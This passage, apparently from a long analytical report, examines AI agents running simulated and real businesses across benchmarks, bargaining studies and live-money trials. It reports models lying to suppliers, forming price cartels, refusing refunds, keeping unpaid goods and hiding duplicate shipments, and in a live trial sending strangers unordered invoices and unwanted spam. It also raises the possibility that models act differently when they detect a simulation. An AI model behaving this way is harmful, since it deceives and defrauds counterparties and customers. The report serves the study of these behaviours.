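| Fixed rule | $15.76 million | Not applicable |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Nine other models | $0.03 million to $0.37 million | 0 to 2 |
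| Four other models | No run survived | 3 |

An unreliable model's best run overstates how well it usually manages a company. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had $6.58 million in the middle of a run but finished its best completed run with $33,000.

The company's competitor has no aims of its own. From time to time, it raises the quality that customers expect. Each rise is the larger of two amounts: a random amount, or 20% to 50% of the company's general improvements that the competitor has not yet matched. If the company has 10 points of unmatched general improvements, expectations rise by at least 2 to 5 points. The competitor is slower to catch up with improvements aimed at a single group of customers.

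Chen and colleagues varied the strength of this competitor while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the company. The model generally did better against a weaker competitor, and much better without one. So competition makes the task harder, but that doesn't mean the model had to outwit anybody, because the competitor doesn't bluff, can't be deterred, and responds in the same way to every manager. The main thing a manager needs to learn about it is which improvements it copies.

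Corporate customers are almost as predictable. A buyer opens below the most it would pay, and each further counter-offer closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. A buyer with a limit of $100 might offer $60, then $80, then $90, and stop replying after a set number of rounds. A patient seller can do well without working out what kind of buyer it faces.

### How the fixed rule came first

The rule sets prices on the first day and never changes them. It spends $6,000 a day on improvements for one customer group and $200 a day on general development. From day 20, it also spends $750 a day on advertising to that group. It adjusts computing capacity to recent use and increases support spending as subscribers increase. If cash drops to $100,000, it stops paying for development and advertising. It does no market research, never reads the social network and makes no offers to corporate customers.

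With no revenue, this spending would take the company from $1 million to $100,000 in a little over four months. The rule therefore depends on subscribers arriving in time, and the people who set it could check whether they did. Many of the models gave their spending less time to work. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly cut spending to protect its cash, and its best run ended with $71,000. Claude Fable 5, which did far better, let its cash fall to about $626,000 by day 30 before its investments paid off.

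The comparison favours the rule in two ways. First, Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule with the same random seed (a number that fixes the simulation's chance events) as the models' runs, and reported the best version. Second, the rule advertises on the most effective channel for its customers, which it looks up in the simulator's table. The models had to work out the best channel from their sales records, and three of the weaker ones chose it less often than random guessing would have. All 24 versions of the rule used the table, so comparing them does not show how much this information helped.

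Like the $2.50 cap on the price of computing time, the rule's development spending partly reflects its designers' understanding of the competitor. About 97% of that spending goes on improvements for one group, which are harder to copy. Claude Fable 5 devoted 88% of its development spending to such improvements, Claude Opus 4.8 51%, and xAI's Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs, 11%. The models had to work this out during play, but the rule's designers fixed its small general development budget in advance, so the search did not have to discover that either.

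A company that follows the rule also gives up most of the market, because it ignores corporate customers. Chen and colleagues estimated that a company could finish with roughly $2.2 billion if it won and kept customers in every group. Corporate customers account for 71% of the revenue in this estimate, before deductions for friction and costs. A company following the rule finishes with less than 1% of the $2.2 billion. The estimate is loose, and nobody has demonstrated a strategy that comes near it. Still, the result fits the earlier point that easy niches are usually small.

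None of the models tested on a shorter, 50-day version of the task finished with more cash than it started with. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that models coordinate decisions poorly even over a short period. But 50 days may be too few to recover the initial costs, given how far Fable 5's cash fell in its best run on the longer version.

### Eight companies in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the automatic competitor with real rivals. Eight companies sell the same three products to the same customers for 500 simulated days. All start with $500,000 in cash and identical stock. Once a week, each manager can change its prices, stock targets, advertising, capacity and research. Managers can see their rivals' prices, but not their cash, stock or plans.

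A formula divides the customers among the companies. It gives every offer an attractiveness v, which depends on price, quality, service and how well customers know the company. The probability that a customer chooses offer k is

exp(v_k) / [exp(v_0) + sum over all offers j of exp(v_j)],

where v_0 is the attractiveness of buying nothing. Suppose that 600 customers choose between two equally attractive offers and buying nothing, and that all three are equally likely. Each company then sells 200 units. If one company cuts its price so that exp(v) doubles for its offer, it sells 300 and its rival 150. Half of its 100 extra sales come from the rival, and half from people who would have bought nothing. The market is therefore contested, but not zero-sum.

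The nine managers were eight language models and one fixed rule, and each market left out one of them. Running each combination with three random seeds gave 27 markets and 216 company results, 24 per manager. The score is the change in a company's value over the 500 days, counting only its cash and what its remaining stock would sell for.

| Rank | Manager | Average score | Bankruptcies in 24 results |
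|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | 0 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | 0 |
| 3 | Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | 0 |
| 4 | Fixed rule | −$47,300 | 0 |
| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0 |
| 7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 3 |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 3 |
| 9 | Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 9 |

Most companies lost money, and the one that followed the rule lost money on average. It never went bankrupt, but this is a modest achievement because the starting cash would cover basic overheads for 1,250 days, so a company had to spend heavily to fail. The rule-following company's cash never fell below about $427,000.

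The order at the top and bottom seems fairly reliable. Yan and colleagues ran all nine line-ups twice more with one of the seeds. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, came first both times, and Claude Sonnet 5 and ByteDance's Doubao came last. The rule came fourth once and third once. Alibaba's Qwen made a profit on average in one repetition and a loss in the other, so its small profit in the main results may be partly due to luck.

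### Choosing a rule for rivals who adapt

Yan and colleagues searched for their rule more carefully than Chen and colleagues did, testing 24 combinations of price, target customers, spending and minimum cash with three random seeds each. The eight rivals in these trial markets also followed fixed rules. Under the winning rule, the company keeps its initial list prices, holds modest stocks, concentrates on mainstream customers and spends $175 a day on development, advertising, reliability and support. None of these choices depends on rivals' prices.

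The choice of settings made a large difference. The best of the 24 rules averaged about $72,000. A version with prices 10% lower averaged $33,000, and one with twice the daily spending averaged $26,000. The worst lost $137,000. The gap between the best and worst rules was larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the chosen rule in the main results. A designer with a simulator can compare rules in advance, but a business that tried 24 policies one after another for 500 days each would need more than 30 years.

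On three new seeds, again with rule-following rivals, the chosen rule gained an average of about $79,000. Against language models, it lost $47,000. The main markets should, if anything, have been easier than the trial markets, because eight companies rather than nine shared the same pool of customers. The most likely explanation is that the language models were harder to compete with. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen each spent more than $80,000 on advertising over the 500 days, while the rule's advertising budget was about $25,000. Nobody has repeated the search against language models, so a better fixed rule may exist.

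Even a rule that loses money can be better than an unreliable manager. Yan and colleagues also tested a company that kept all its initial settings and made no decisions. With the one seed they used, the fixed rule beat this inactive company by $99,000 to $145,000, depending on which model it replaced. But the inactive company beat two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 by $132,000 and Doubao by $338,000.

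GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both simulations. It finished behind the rule in the software company but beat the rule by $146,000 on average in the shared market. Fixed rules may work against an automatic competitor and fail against capable rivals, and the drop from $79,000 to a loss supports this. But part of the difference may also come from how each team made its rule, because Chen and colleagues tuned theirs on the same events the models would face, whereas Yan and colleagues tuned theirs on different seeds.

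### What the leading managers did

The best managers mostly controlled their own costs. GPT-6 Astra kept comparing its stock and capacity with actual sales. In one market, it noticed on day 7 that it had spare capacity and cancelled an expansion for a refund of $6,600. In another, it stopped ordering stock on day 490. Over the last ten days, its cash rose from about $549,000 to $583,000 as it sold what it had, and it finished with only 53 unsold units. It had to plan for the end of the simulation, but it didn't need to understand the other companies to do this.

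GPT-5.6 Sol's revenue averaged $1.84 million, compared with Astra's $1.46 million, and it spent more than twice as much as Astra on advertising. When sales weakened, Sol reduced its capacity again. Qwen wrote down in advance when it would reverse a decision. It once cut a price from $47 to $40 as a test, and restored it when sales missed the target it had set. Qwen kept similar notes in markets where it lost money, so this habit was not enough by itself to make a profit. It made a profit in 11 of its 24 markets, while Astra did so in all 24 and Sol in 23.

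Yan and colleagues suggest that the leaders' advantage came from matching regular spending to actual demand. The notes they quote from these three managers concern stock, capacity, prices and budgets, not what rivals knew or wanted. This is only weak evidence that the leaders did not model their rivals, because the paper quotes only some of the notes and a manager can react to a rival's price without writing down the reason.

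Doubao, which came last, did respond to a rival's prices. In one market, it cut the price of its most expensive product from $130 to $125 to match DeepSeek V4 Pro. In another, it matched DeepSeek's prices on two products and then offered discounts on top. Copying a price doesn't require understanding why the rival chose it, and DeepSeek was a poor example to follow because it was losing money on average.

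Price-matching explains only some of Doubao's losses. On day 105 of one market, it set stock targets of 10,000 units each for two products, although a company with basic capacity can deliver only 60 units a day. The resulting orders reduced its cash from about $467,000 to $57 in a day. It went bankrupt on day 110 with a warehouse full of goods, and no competitor had to exploit the mistake.

Claude Sonnet 5 failed to submit 24% of its weekly decisions, usually because it used up its allowance of replies, text or time. When this happened, its earlier settings stayed in force for another week. Its rank therefore reflects how reliably it worked with the software as well as how good its decisions were.

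These cases suggest that differences in the managers' results came more from ordinary competence than from skill against opponents. However, the simulation leaves out many situations in which such skill would matter. Managers cannot talk to one another, suppliers never run short, and there are no lenders or regulators.

### Gains that rivals pay for, and gains they do not

Yan and colleagues also measured how much each model's presence hurt the other companies. They compared a market where the model managed one company with the same market where the fixed rule managed it, keeping the other seven managers and the seed the same.

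With Astra in charge, the company scored $116,000 more than under the rule, and the other seven companies together scored $350,000 more. With Sol in charge, the company scored $132,000 more, but the others together scored $221,000 less. Sol's strategy of selling more took more customers, and Sol added more orders than Astra in every seed. Astra's rivals also lost revenue, but they cut their spending by more than the revenue they lost.

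If this result holds, a manager can earn the most without making its rivals poorer. This would matter to an accumulator, because companies losing money have a reason to find out who is taking their customers. But the evidence is limited. Astra's presence improved the market's total in all three seeds, while Sol's reduced it in two of three. Yan and colleagues checked the effects of one model on another across five runs, and only 4 of the 56 effects were larger than their typical variation between runs. They also did not establish that Astra caused its rivals to spend less.

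### Vending machines and dishonest suppliers

In both simulated companies, the main sources of supply are honest. *Vending-Bench 2* adds suppliers who may cheat. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. A model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has a year to make as much money as it can. It finds wholesalers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The model must pay a daily fee of $2 for the machine, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

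Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, and others attract the model with one offer and then try to substitute a worse one. Deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers write to demand refunds.

Trusting such suppliers too much is a basic failure of opponent modelling. An agent that assumes a quoted price is the market price has not considered that the supplier might want to overcharge it. If a wholesaler charges $2.00 for a can that others sell for $1.00, and the agent resells it for $2.50, the agent earns 50 cents a can instead of $1.50. It may never notice the overcharge, because it is still making a profit.

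As with buying computing time, fixed rules can prevent most of this loss. Getting quotes from several wholesalers exposes a high one, checking each invoice against the agreed terms catches any change, and keeping a second supplier limits the damage if the first closes. According to Andon Labs, the best models work steadily throughout the year and get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. A model that finds a better supplier needs less skill at negotiating against a difficult one.

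A model's success in this business does little to predict its success in another. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 with the vending machine, while Chen and colleagues put Claude Fable 5's average at about $5,700. In the simulated software company, Fable 5 reached $12.63 million in its best run and Opus 4.7 reached $71,000. Chen and colleagues point out that a vending business grows steadily once it has good suppliers, while the software company needs large investments that pay off much later. A model may be good at buying cheaply but bad at waiting for investments to pay off, or the reverse.

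### The same models alone and in competition

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can undercut one another's prices, trade or cooperate, but each model's score is its own bank balance. The same models also run the business alone in a separate version, so their results with and without rivals can be compared, as described at the start.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives September results for three new models. Each ran the business alone six times, and the three then competed in four Arena games.

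| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol came first both times and won three of the four games. The other two models changed places, but only $164 separated them in the Arena. Competition reduced every model's earnings without changing the leader, which suggests that running the business well explains most of Sol's success. Claude Opus 5.5 lost the smallest share of its earnings. It may be relatively good at dealing with rivals, or a business with lower earnings may have less to lose.

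With only three models, the model that did best in the solo version would also come first in the Arena a third of the time by chance. The solo version still includes dishonest suppliers, so it doesn't measure execution alone, and the comparison shows only what happens when rival sellers are added.

In solo runs, without competitors, GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Differences between closely ranked models mean little because each average comes from five or six runs, and individual runs vary a great deal.

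Computing costs also matter if an agent has to pay for its own computation. A simulated year costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. Astra earned $1,087 more, but $706 of that would go on its higher fees. In a business ten times smaller, with the same fees, Sol would be well ahead. A cheaper model could also run several machines for what Astra costs to run one, if there were enough good locations.

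### Whether misconduct pays

Under the models' instructions, only the final bank balance counts. Many models have cheated. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but it lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and wrote down a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

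Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

A lie can get a buyer a lower price in a single deal. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda, and its supplier had refused to discount the price to $1.00. The model then told a second wholesaler that it was currently paying $1.00, and the wholesaler matched that price, cutting the cost of a soda by 26%. In another run, the model multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. It also described a three-week relationship as having lasted several months.

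This kind of bluff requires so little information about the particular supplier that the model could send the same message to any wholesaler. Sellers will often match a competitor's price, so the model only has to claim a price that is low enough to help and high enough to be believable.

Over a whole year, honesty did not seem to hold a model back. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied, yet when running alone it earned more than any of the models that lied. GPT-5.5, whose quoted prices also matched the real ones, averaged only $7,524. Honest models finished both at the top and well below it, so general ability probably matters more than willingness to lie. Opus 5 earned its $11,182 with no rivals to collude with, so its cartels cannot explain that result.

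Comparing different models cannot settle whether lying raises earnings, because Astra might have earned even more by lying and Opus 5.5 might have earned less by telling the truth. A better test would run one model many times and, in half of the runs, impose a ban on lying that the model obeyed. The test would also have to include competition, since a cartel depends on whether its members keep their word. If two machines both charge $3 for a can that costs $1 and sell 50 cans each, each makes $100. If one secretly drops its price to $2.50 and sells 90 cans, it makes $135, and the other makes $20 on the remaining 10. To profit from a cartel, a member has to judge whether the others will cheat, or at least notice quickly when they do.

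The simulated suppliers may also be too easy to fool. Chen and colleagues criticised Vending-Bench because a language model plays the supplier and may reward unrealistic promises, so they made the customers in their own simulation follow fixed formulas. A real wholesaler can ask to see a competitor's invoice, check a buyer's history or warn other wholesalers, and a buyer caught lying may have to pay in advance from then on.

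Models might also behave differently if they detect that no real people are involved. The instructions in CEO Arena refer to simulated days and weeks, while Vending-Bench 2 describes the job as working for a company called Vendings and Stuff. A model that detects the simulation may lie more because no one gets hurt, or less because it treats the task as a possible test of its honesty.

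## Bargaining and pricing experiments that isolate opponent modelling

The managers in the simulated companies differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much any one skill contributed. Bargaining experiments can change far fewer things at a time. Researchers can give the same language model the same negotiation with and without a model of its opponent, which is the most direct way to measure what opponent modelling adds.

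### Simulating the other side before replying

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle repeatedly over the price of an item. The item costs the seller 43 to produce, and the buyer can spend at most 63. Each side knows only its own figure. A price of 53 gives each side a gain of 10, while a price of 48 gives the buyer 15 and the seller 5. If they don't agree within ten turns, both get nothing. After each negotiation they start another, with a record of the earlier ones.

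The record alone did not help much. When two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times, their results at the end were mostly no better than at the start. Liu and colleagues tried seven sets of instructions, each for a fixed bargaining style such as being cunning, faking desperation or insisting on fairness, and none worked best against every opponent.

Their own method adapts fictitious play, an old procedure from game theory. A player assumes that the opponent will keep acting as it has on average so far, and chooses the best reply to that. At each of its turns, the agent goes through four steps:

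1. It lists five different strategies, such as splitting the difference, and writes a message with an offer for each.
2. Another language model reads the record of past negotiations, summarises how the opponent tends to behave, and plays the opponent's part. Where it is unsure, its instructions are to assume whatever is best for the agent, which encourages the agent to try untested offers.
3. The agent plays out the rest of the negotiation against this stand-in, once for each message.
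4. It sends the message that led to the largest gain. When the real opponent replies, the process begins again.

Suppose a buyer is considering offers of 45 and 49. In the simulation, offering 45 irritates the seller and leads to a deal at 54, while offering 49 leads to a deal at 50. The buyer therefore offers 49, expecting to gain 13 instead of 9. It has predicted the seller's behaviour without working out the seller's costs.

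### What the simulation adds

The table shows gains over the same model without any of these additions, against a Gemini opponent. The paper gives no unit, so the figures are useful only for comparing methods. In "Evaluator", a model read the record and chose among the candidate messages without simulating replies. In "No strategy list", the agent simulated replies to five messages but did not plan different strategies.

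| Model and role | Longer reasoning | Evaluator | Simulation, no strategy list | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | −1.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +1.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +11.6 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | Not available | −1.8 | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | Not available | +10.6 | −1.3 | +14.7 |

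The full method came first in all six cases, but its lead was often smaller than the uncertainty of roughly 1 to 3 points. The lead was clearest with Qwen3 as a buyer. As a seller, Qwen3 gained almost as much from the evaluator as from the full method. Longer reasoning was an unreliable substitute, making results worse in two of four cases.

When the agent predicted the opponent but had no list of strategies, the gain mostly or entirely disappeared in four of the six cases. An agent can only choose the best of the offers it has generated, so part of the full method's success came from having more varied offers.

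Simulation also takes a lot of computation. With four candidate messages, Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) as it did without the method. With ten candidates, it used about 29 times as many but gained hardly any more. Liu and colleagues give no token counts for the other methods, so it is unclear how those would have done with the same amount of computation.

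These results support the weak objection, that accumulation takes some adversarial skill, more than the strong one. A buyer that never pays more than 63 cannot lose money in this game, however badly it understands the seller. Liu and colleagues prove that no single policy is best against every opponent, but their proof relies on an opponent that accepts only the message the agent is least likely to send. It therefore does not show how far a sensible fixed rule would fall short of the best policy against ordinary sellers.

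### Learning from profits or reasoning about a rival

An agent can also adapt to a rival without predicting its replies, by repeating whatever has worked well. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. In its main market, two sellers offer identical goods, customers buy from the cheaper one, and the sellers split the sales if their prices tie. Standard learning algorithms, which adjust their prices based on past results, usually end up charging little more than cost. Those given only their own profits as feedback take between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle there.

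One type of language-model seller, the "summary seller", received only a summary of its own results and chose every 25 periods how often to charge each price. Over 2,000 periods, it earned 71% to 72% of the profit against each of four standard algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while they were still trying out higher prices.

To find out how the summary seller chose its prices, Bichler and colleagues built a rule that imitates it. The rule gives each price the score

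v − a × f − b × d.

Here v is the recent profit at that price, f measures recent failures at that price, and d is how many steps the price is above the seller's most common recent price (zero if it is lower). The weights a and b come from the data, and a was close to zero. The rule shifts some choices towards high-scoring prices and otherwise works as before.

When this rule took the language model's place, its final prices were closer to the model's than those of any alternative, including two that used the rival's prices. The rival affects the score only through the seller's own profits, so a simple search can apparently replace an opponent model when rivals learn slowly. However, certain sequences of rival prices would make the rule fall further and further behind the best single price.

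A "full-history seller" saw all recent prices, including the rival's, and set a new price every period. Its notes mentioned concerns such as avoiding a price war 94% of the time, compared with 34% for the summary seller. It sometimes passed up a profitable undercut because it expected the rival to lower prices in response. Such notes may not reflect how a model reaches its decisions.

This reasoning worked against some rivals but not others. In one run, the full-history seller, a language model, took 63% of the profit against a standard algorithm called Exp3. Another algorithm, coin betting, calculated from the visible prices what every possible price would have earned. It priced one or two steps below the full-history seller's high price and took 71% of the profit. The full-history seller kept its high price for about 200 periods before abandoning it.

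The two types of seller differed in what they saw and how often they acted, so their profits don't measure the value of reasoning about rivals. Further trials showed that more detailed information prompted such reasoning. When sellers had full histories and could see rival prices, 96% to 99% of the notes concerned the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when they had summaries and rival prices were hidden. An accumulator may therefore use little of its strategic ability until it has information about particular rivals.

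### When rivals gain together

Rival sellers can all earn more by keeping prices high without an explicit agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. The models in Vending-Bench Arena formed open cartels, but two full-history sellers could keep prices high just by watching each other. Their customers kept 15% of the gains from trade, compared with 95% when both sellers were summary sellers.

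Sometimes this takes very little understanding of the rival. In one run, the full-history seller, a language model, competed against a rule that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after failing to sell. The model began matching the rule's price in the third period. Each tie counted as a sale, so both prices rose to the maximum by period 21, and the sellers then split the profit equally.

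Instructions about future rounds can also change the result. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each, with shares set by the Tullock formula. When told to consider only the current round, the agents reached the equilibrium, in which each bids 0.50 and nets 0.50. If both bid 0.10 instead, each would still get half the resource but would net 0.90.

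Telling agents to maximise their earnings over many rounds mainly made them cautious. They cooperated when the designers also explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and told them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The designers therefore supplied much of the strategy, as they do with a fixed rule.

Punishment matters because each agent has a reason to cheat. If one bids 0.10, the other can raise its net gain from 0.90 to about 1.21 by bidding 0.35. But if the first agent then bids 0.50 permanently, the cheater loses 0.40 in every later round. Cheating is therefore profitable only at the very end. In a related game in which agents chose how much to produce, one agent increased its output in the last two rounds.

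The agents' models of each other were crude. Yao and colleagues found that each agent assumed its rival's payoffs were like its own. Cooperation broke down when their payoffs were very different, and in larger groups when agents saw only the total of everyone's choices.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found high prices without such detailed hints. In their markets, firms choose how much to produce, and total output sets the price. OpenAI's older GPT-4 model reached the equilibrium in all three runs against a firm that always produced the equilibrium amount, and in all three against a firm that calculated its best response to the previous period. But in nine runs against a copy of itself, it held back production, and average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the equilibrium price.

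Profits were also usually above the equilibrium level, though the two copies did not always share them evenly. GPT-4 succeeded against the other firms, so simple incompetence probably does not explain the high prices. But the high prices do not prove that either copy understood the other, since both may have arrived at low output by chance and found it profitable.

In markets of five GPT-4 firms, the four largest held back production. The smallest, whose equilibrium market share was 5%, produced more than its equilibrium amount and at times made more than twice its equilibrium profit. A small accumulator might also benefit from larger rivals' restraint. However, when Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms with programs that always made the best short-term response, prices fell almost to the equilibrium level. Tacit collusion can let an accumulator avoid a fight with its rivals,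 but it depends on their cooperation and gives customers and competition authorities a reason to object.

### Changing what an opponent learns

An agent can respond to an opponent and also influence how it learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained small language models to do this in simple repeated games. An ordinary learner updated its policy after every 20-round game. The "shaper" updated only after five games, and training rewarded it for its total over all five. It could therefore learn moves that increased its later reward by changing the opponent's behaviour.

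In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, and both suffer if neither does. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, both hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hares is safer. The table gives average rewards per round.

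| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often enough at first to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. In the stag hunt, it helped both players. The shaper had no separate model of the opponent and used only the last moves and a count of earlier outcomes. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current game did not produce the same effect, so the effect depended on the shaper's training.

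These opponents were easy to influence because they treated the shaper as a fixed part of their surroundings and could not leave the game. In matching pennies, an opponent that kept choosing at random would have kept the shaper's average payoff at zero. Garcia Segura and colleagues also used a model with only about two billion parameters and games with two possible moves, conditions very different from those in a market.

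An accumulator risks being the ordinary learner, because a counterparty can use the quick feedback from small trades to choose what the accumulator learns. A fixed limit on price or order size would help, because the counterparty could not train the accumulator to drop it.

### A market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's real possessions. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents then negotiated in a workplace chat program without consulting them. In the version whose deals people carried out, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

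Three other versions of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Across all four versions, 161 items sold at least twice, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus earned about $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid about $2.45 less as a buyer. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

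The experiment swapped one model for another, so it cannot separate strategic skill from general ability. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Opus may have judged its rivals better, had a better idea of the ruby's value, or written a more attractive advertisement.

Aggressive bargaining does not seem to explain the gap. Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices beforehand. A better test would add opponent simulation to Haiku and measure how much of the gap this closed.

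Even if the whole gap came from strategic skill, an accumulator could not count on that advantage once its counterparties had equally good models. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel, and the price would rise by only about 23 cents.

Whether the gap matters depends on the business. An extra $2.68 on all 186 sales would total only about $500. But the average price was $20.05, so the advantage was about 13% for sellers and 12% for buyers. A trader who buys an item for $20 and resells it for $22 makes $2. Paying $2.45 less and charging $2.68 more would raise that profit to $7.13. If the buyer's 12% advantage also held for large purchases, it would save about $2,400 on a $20,000 computer, but Anthropic did not test this.

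Most people who got worse deals did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of deals made by Opus and Haiku almost identically. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. Gains that nobody notices provoke less resistance and are easier to keep. However, these were colleagues trading spare belongings in a market that Anthropic had not made especially adversarial, and a professional buyer who compares prices would be more likely to notice a 13% difference.

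## Trials with real money and live counterparties

In Project Deal, the buyers and sellers had already gathered in one chat program and wanted to trade, but an agent that starts a business has to find its own customers. In 2026, two companies published trials in which agents tried to do this with real money. In an older, longer experiment, the agent had plenty of customers, but some of them tried to trick it.

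### Fifteen new businesses

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), AI models thought up 15 businesses, opened them online and competed to make the most profit, but all 15 lost money. Each business had $1,000 and 77 hours, according to SnipVote's pair of AI-written summaries, also titled *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026).

| Maker of the model | Businesses | Sales in total | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
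|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
| Google | 5 | 1 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

The averages calculated from Andon Labs' figures for each business match those in the summaries, which identify the OpenAI model as GPT-6.2 Astra and the Anthropic model as Claude Fable 5.2. According to one summary, Astra lost the least because it avoided advertising. It must have spent money on something, since one of its businesses lost $254 without making a sale, but spending little clearly helped. An agent that did nothing would have done better than all 15 businesses, just as the best bid for the company of unknown value was zero.

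Ranking by sales instead changes the order. According to the summary, Claude's revenue was $698. If that is right, its five businesses spent about $1,700 in total and got back 41 cents per dollar, while Astra's got back nothing. The summary also lists no revenue for any other model, but Andon Labs lists one sale by a Google business, so the summary's figures may not be fully reliable.

With five businesses per model, luck could explain part of the ranking. One Claude business, which sold funeral programmes, lost $503, while the other four lost an average of $128 each. The gap between Claude and Astra could therefore easily be due to chance. The gap between Astra and Google's model is probably real, but it may reflect only how much each spent.

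### One agent for a day, then seven for three days

Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran two similar trials. It has a stake in the subject and stresses the agents' worst behaviour in its headlines, but it published full records of the second trial.

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first trial, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent 24 hours in July trying to expand an existing health app. It started with $350 and 61 users, and finished with $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue. Several platforms kept it from posting or advertising, its payment cards didn't work, and it lost three hours when a web browser used up the computer's memory. It spent $99.50 on a campaign in which 50 paid testers would try the app. It set up the campaign to encourage these testers to buy the app, so any resulting sales would have partly returned its own money. In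 the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free.

In the second trial, seven models each had $300 and up to 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of people's software. It persuaded one person to recommend the service publicly in exchange for a free check, but nobody paid. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. xAI's Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite CVs and emailed hundreds of job seekers, some of whom told it to stop. One of them complained on a public forum about getting roughly three messages a day. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents once it learned of the complaints, and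 cancelled the invoices.

The agents spent about $360 on their businesses, while the computation to run them cost about $2,800. This was roughly $400 per agent, so each would have needed a $400 profit in three days to cover its computation. In the July trial, the company put the total loss at $447, and most of the difference between that and the missing $99.50 was presumably also computation. None of these agents had a cost advantage to make up for a lack of strategic skill.

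### What stopped the agents

The table lists the main obstacle in each case that Bottleneck Labs described in some detail.

| Agent and task | Result | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, existing health app | Five more users, no revenue | Platforms' refusals, faulty payment tools, a computer crash |
| Qwen 3.8, software checks | One recommendation, no buyers | Limits on its email, no sign of paying demand |
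| Grok 4.5, CV rewriting | Complaints | Offers that recipients didn't want, limits on its email |
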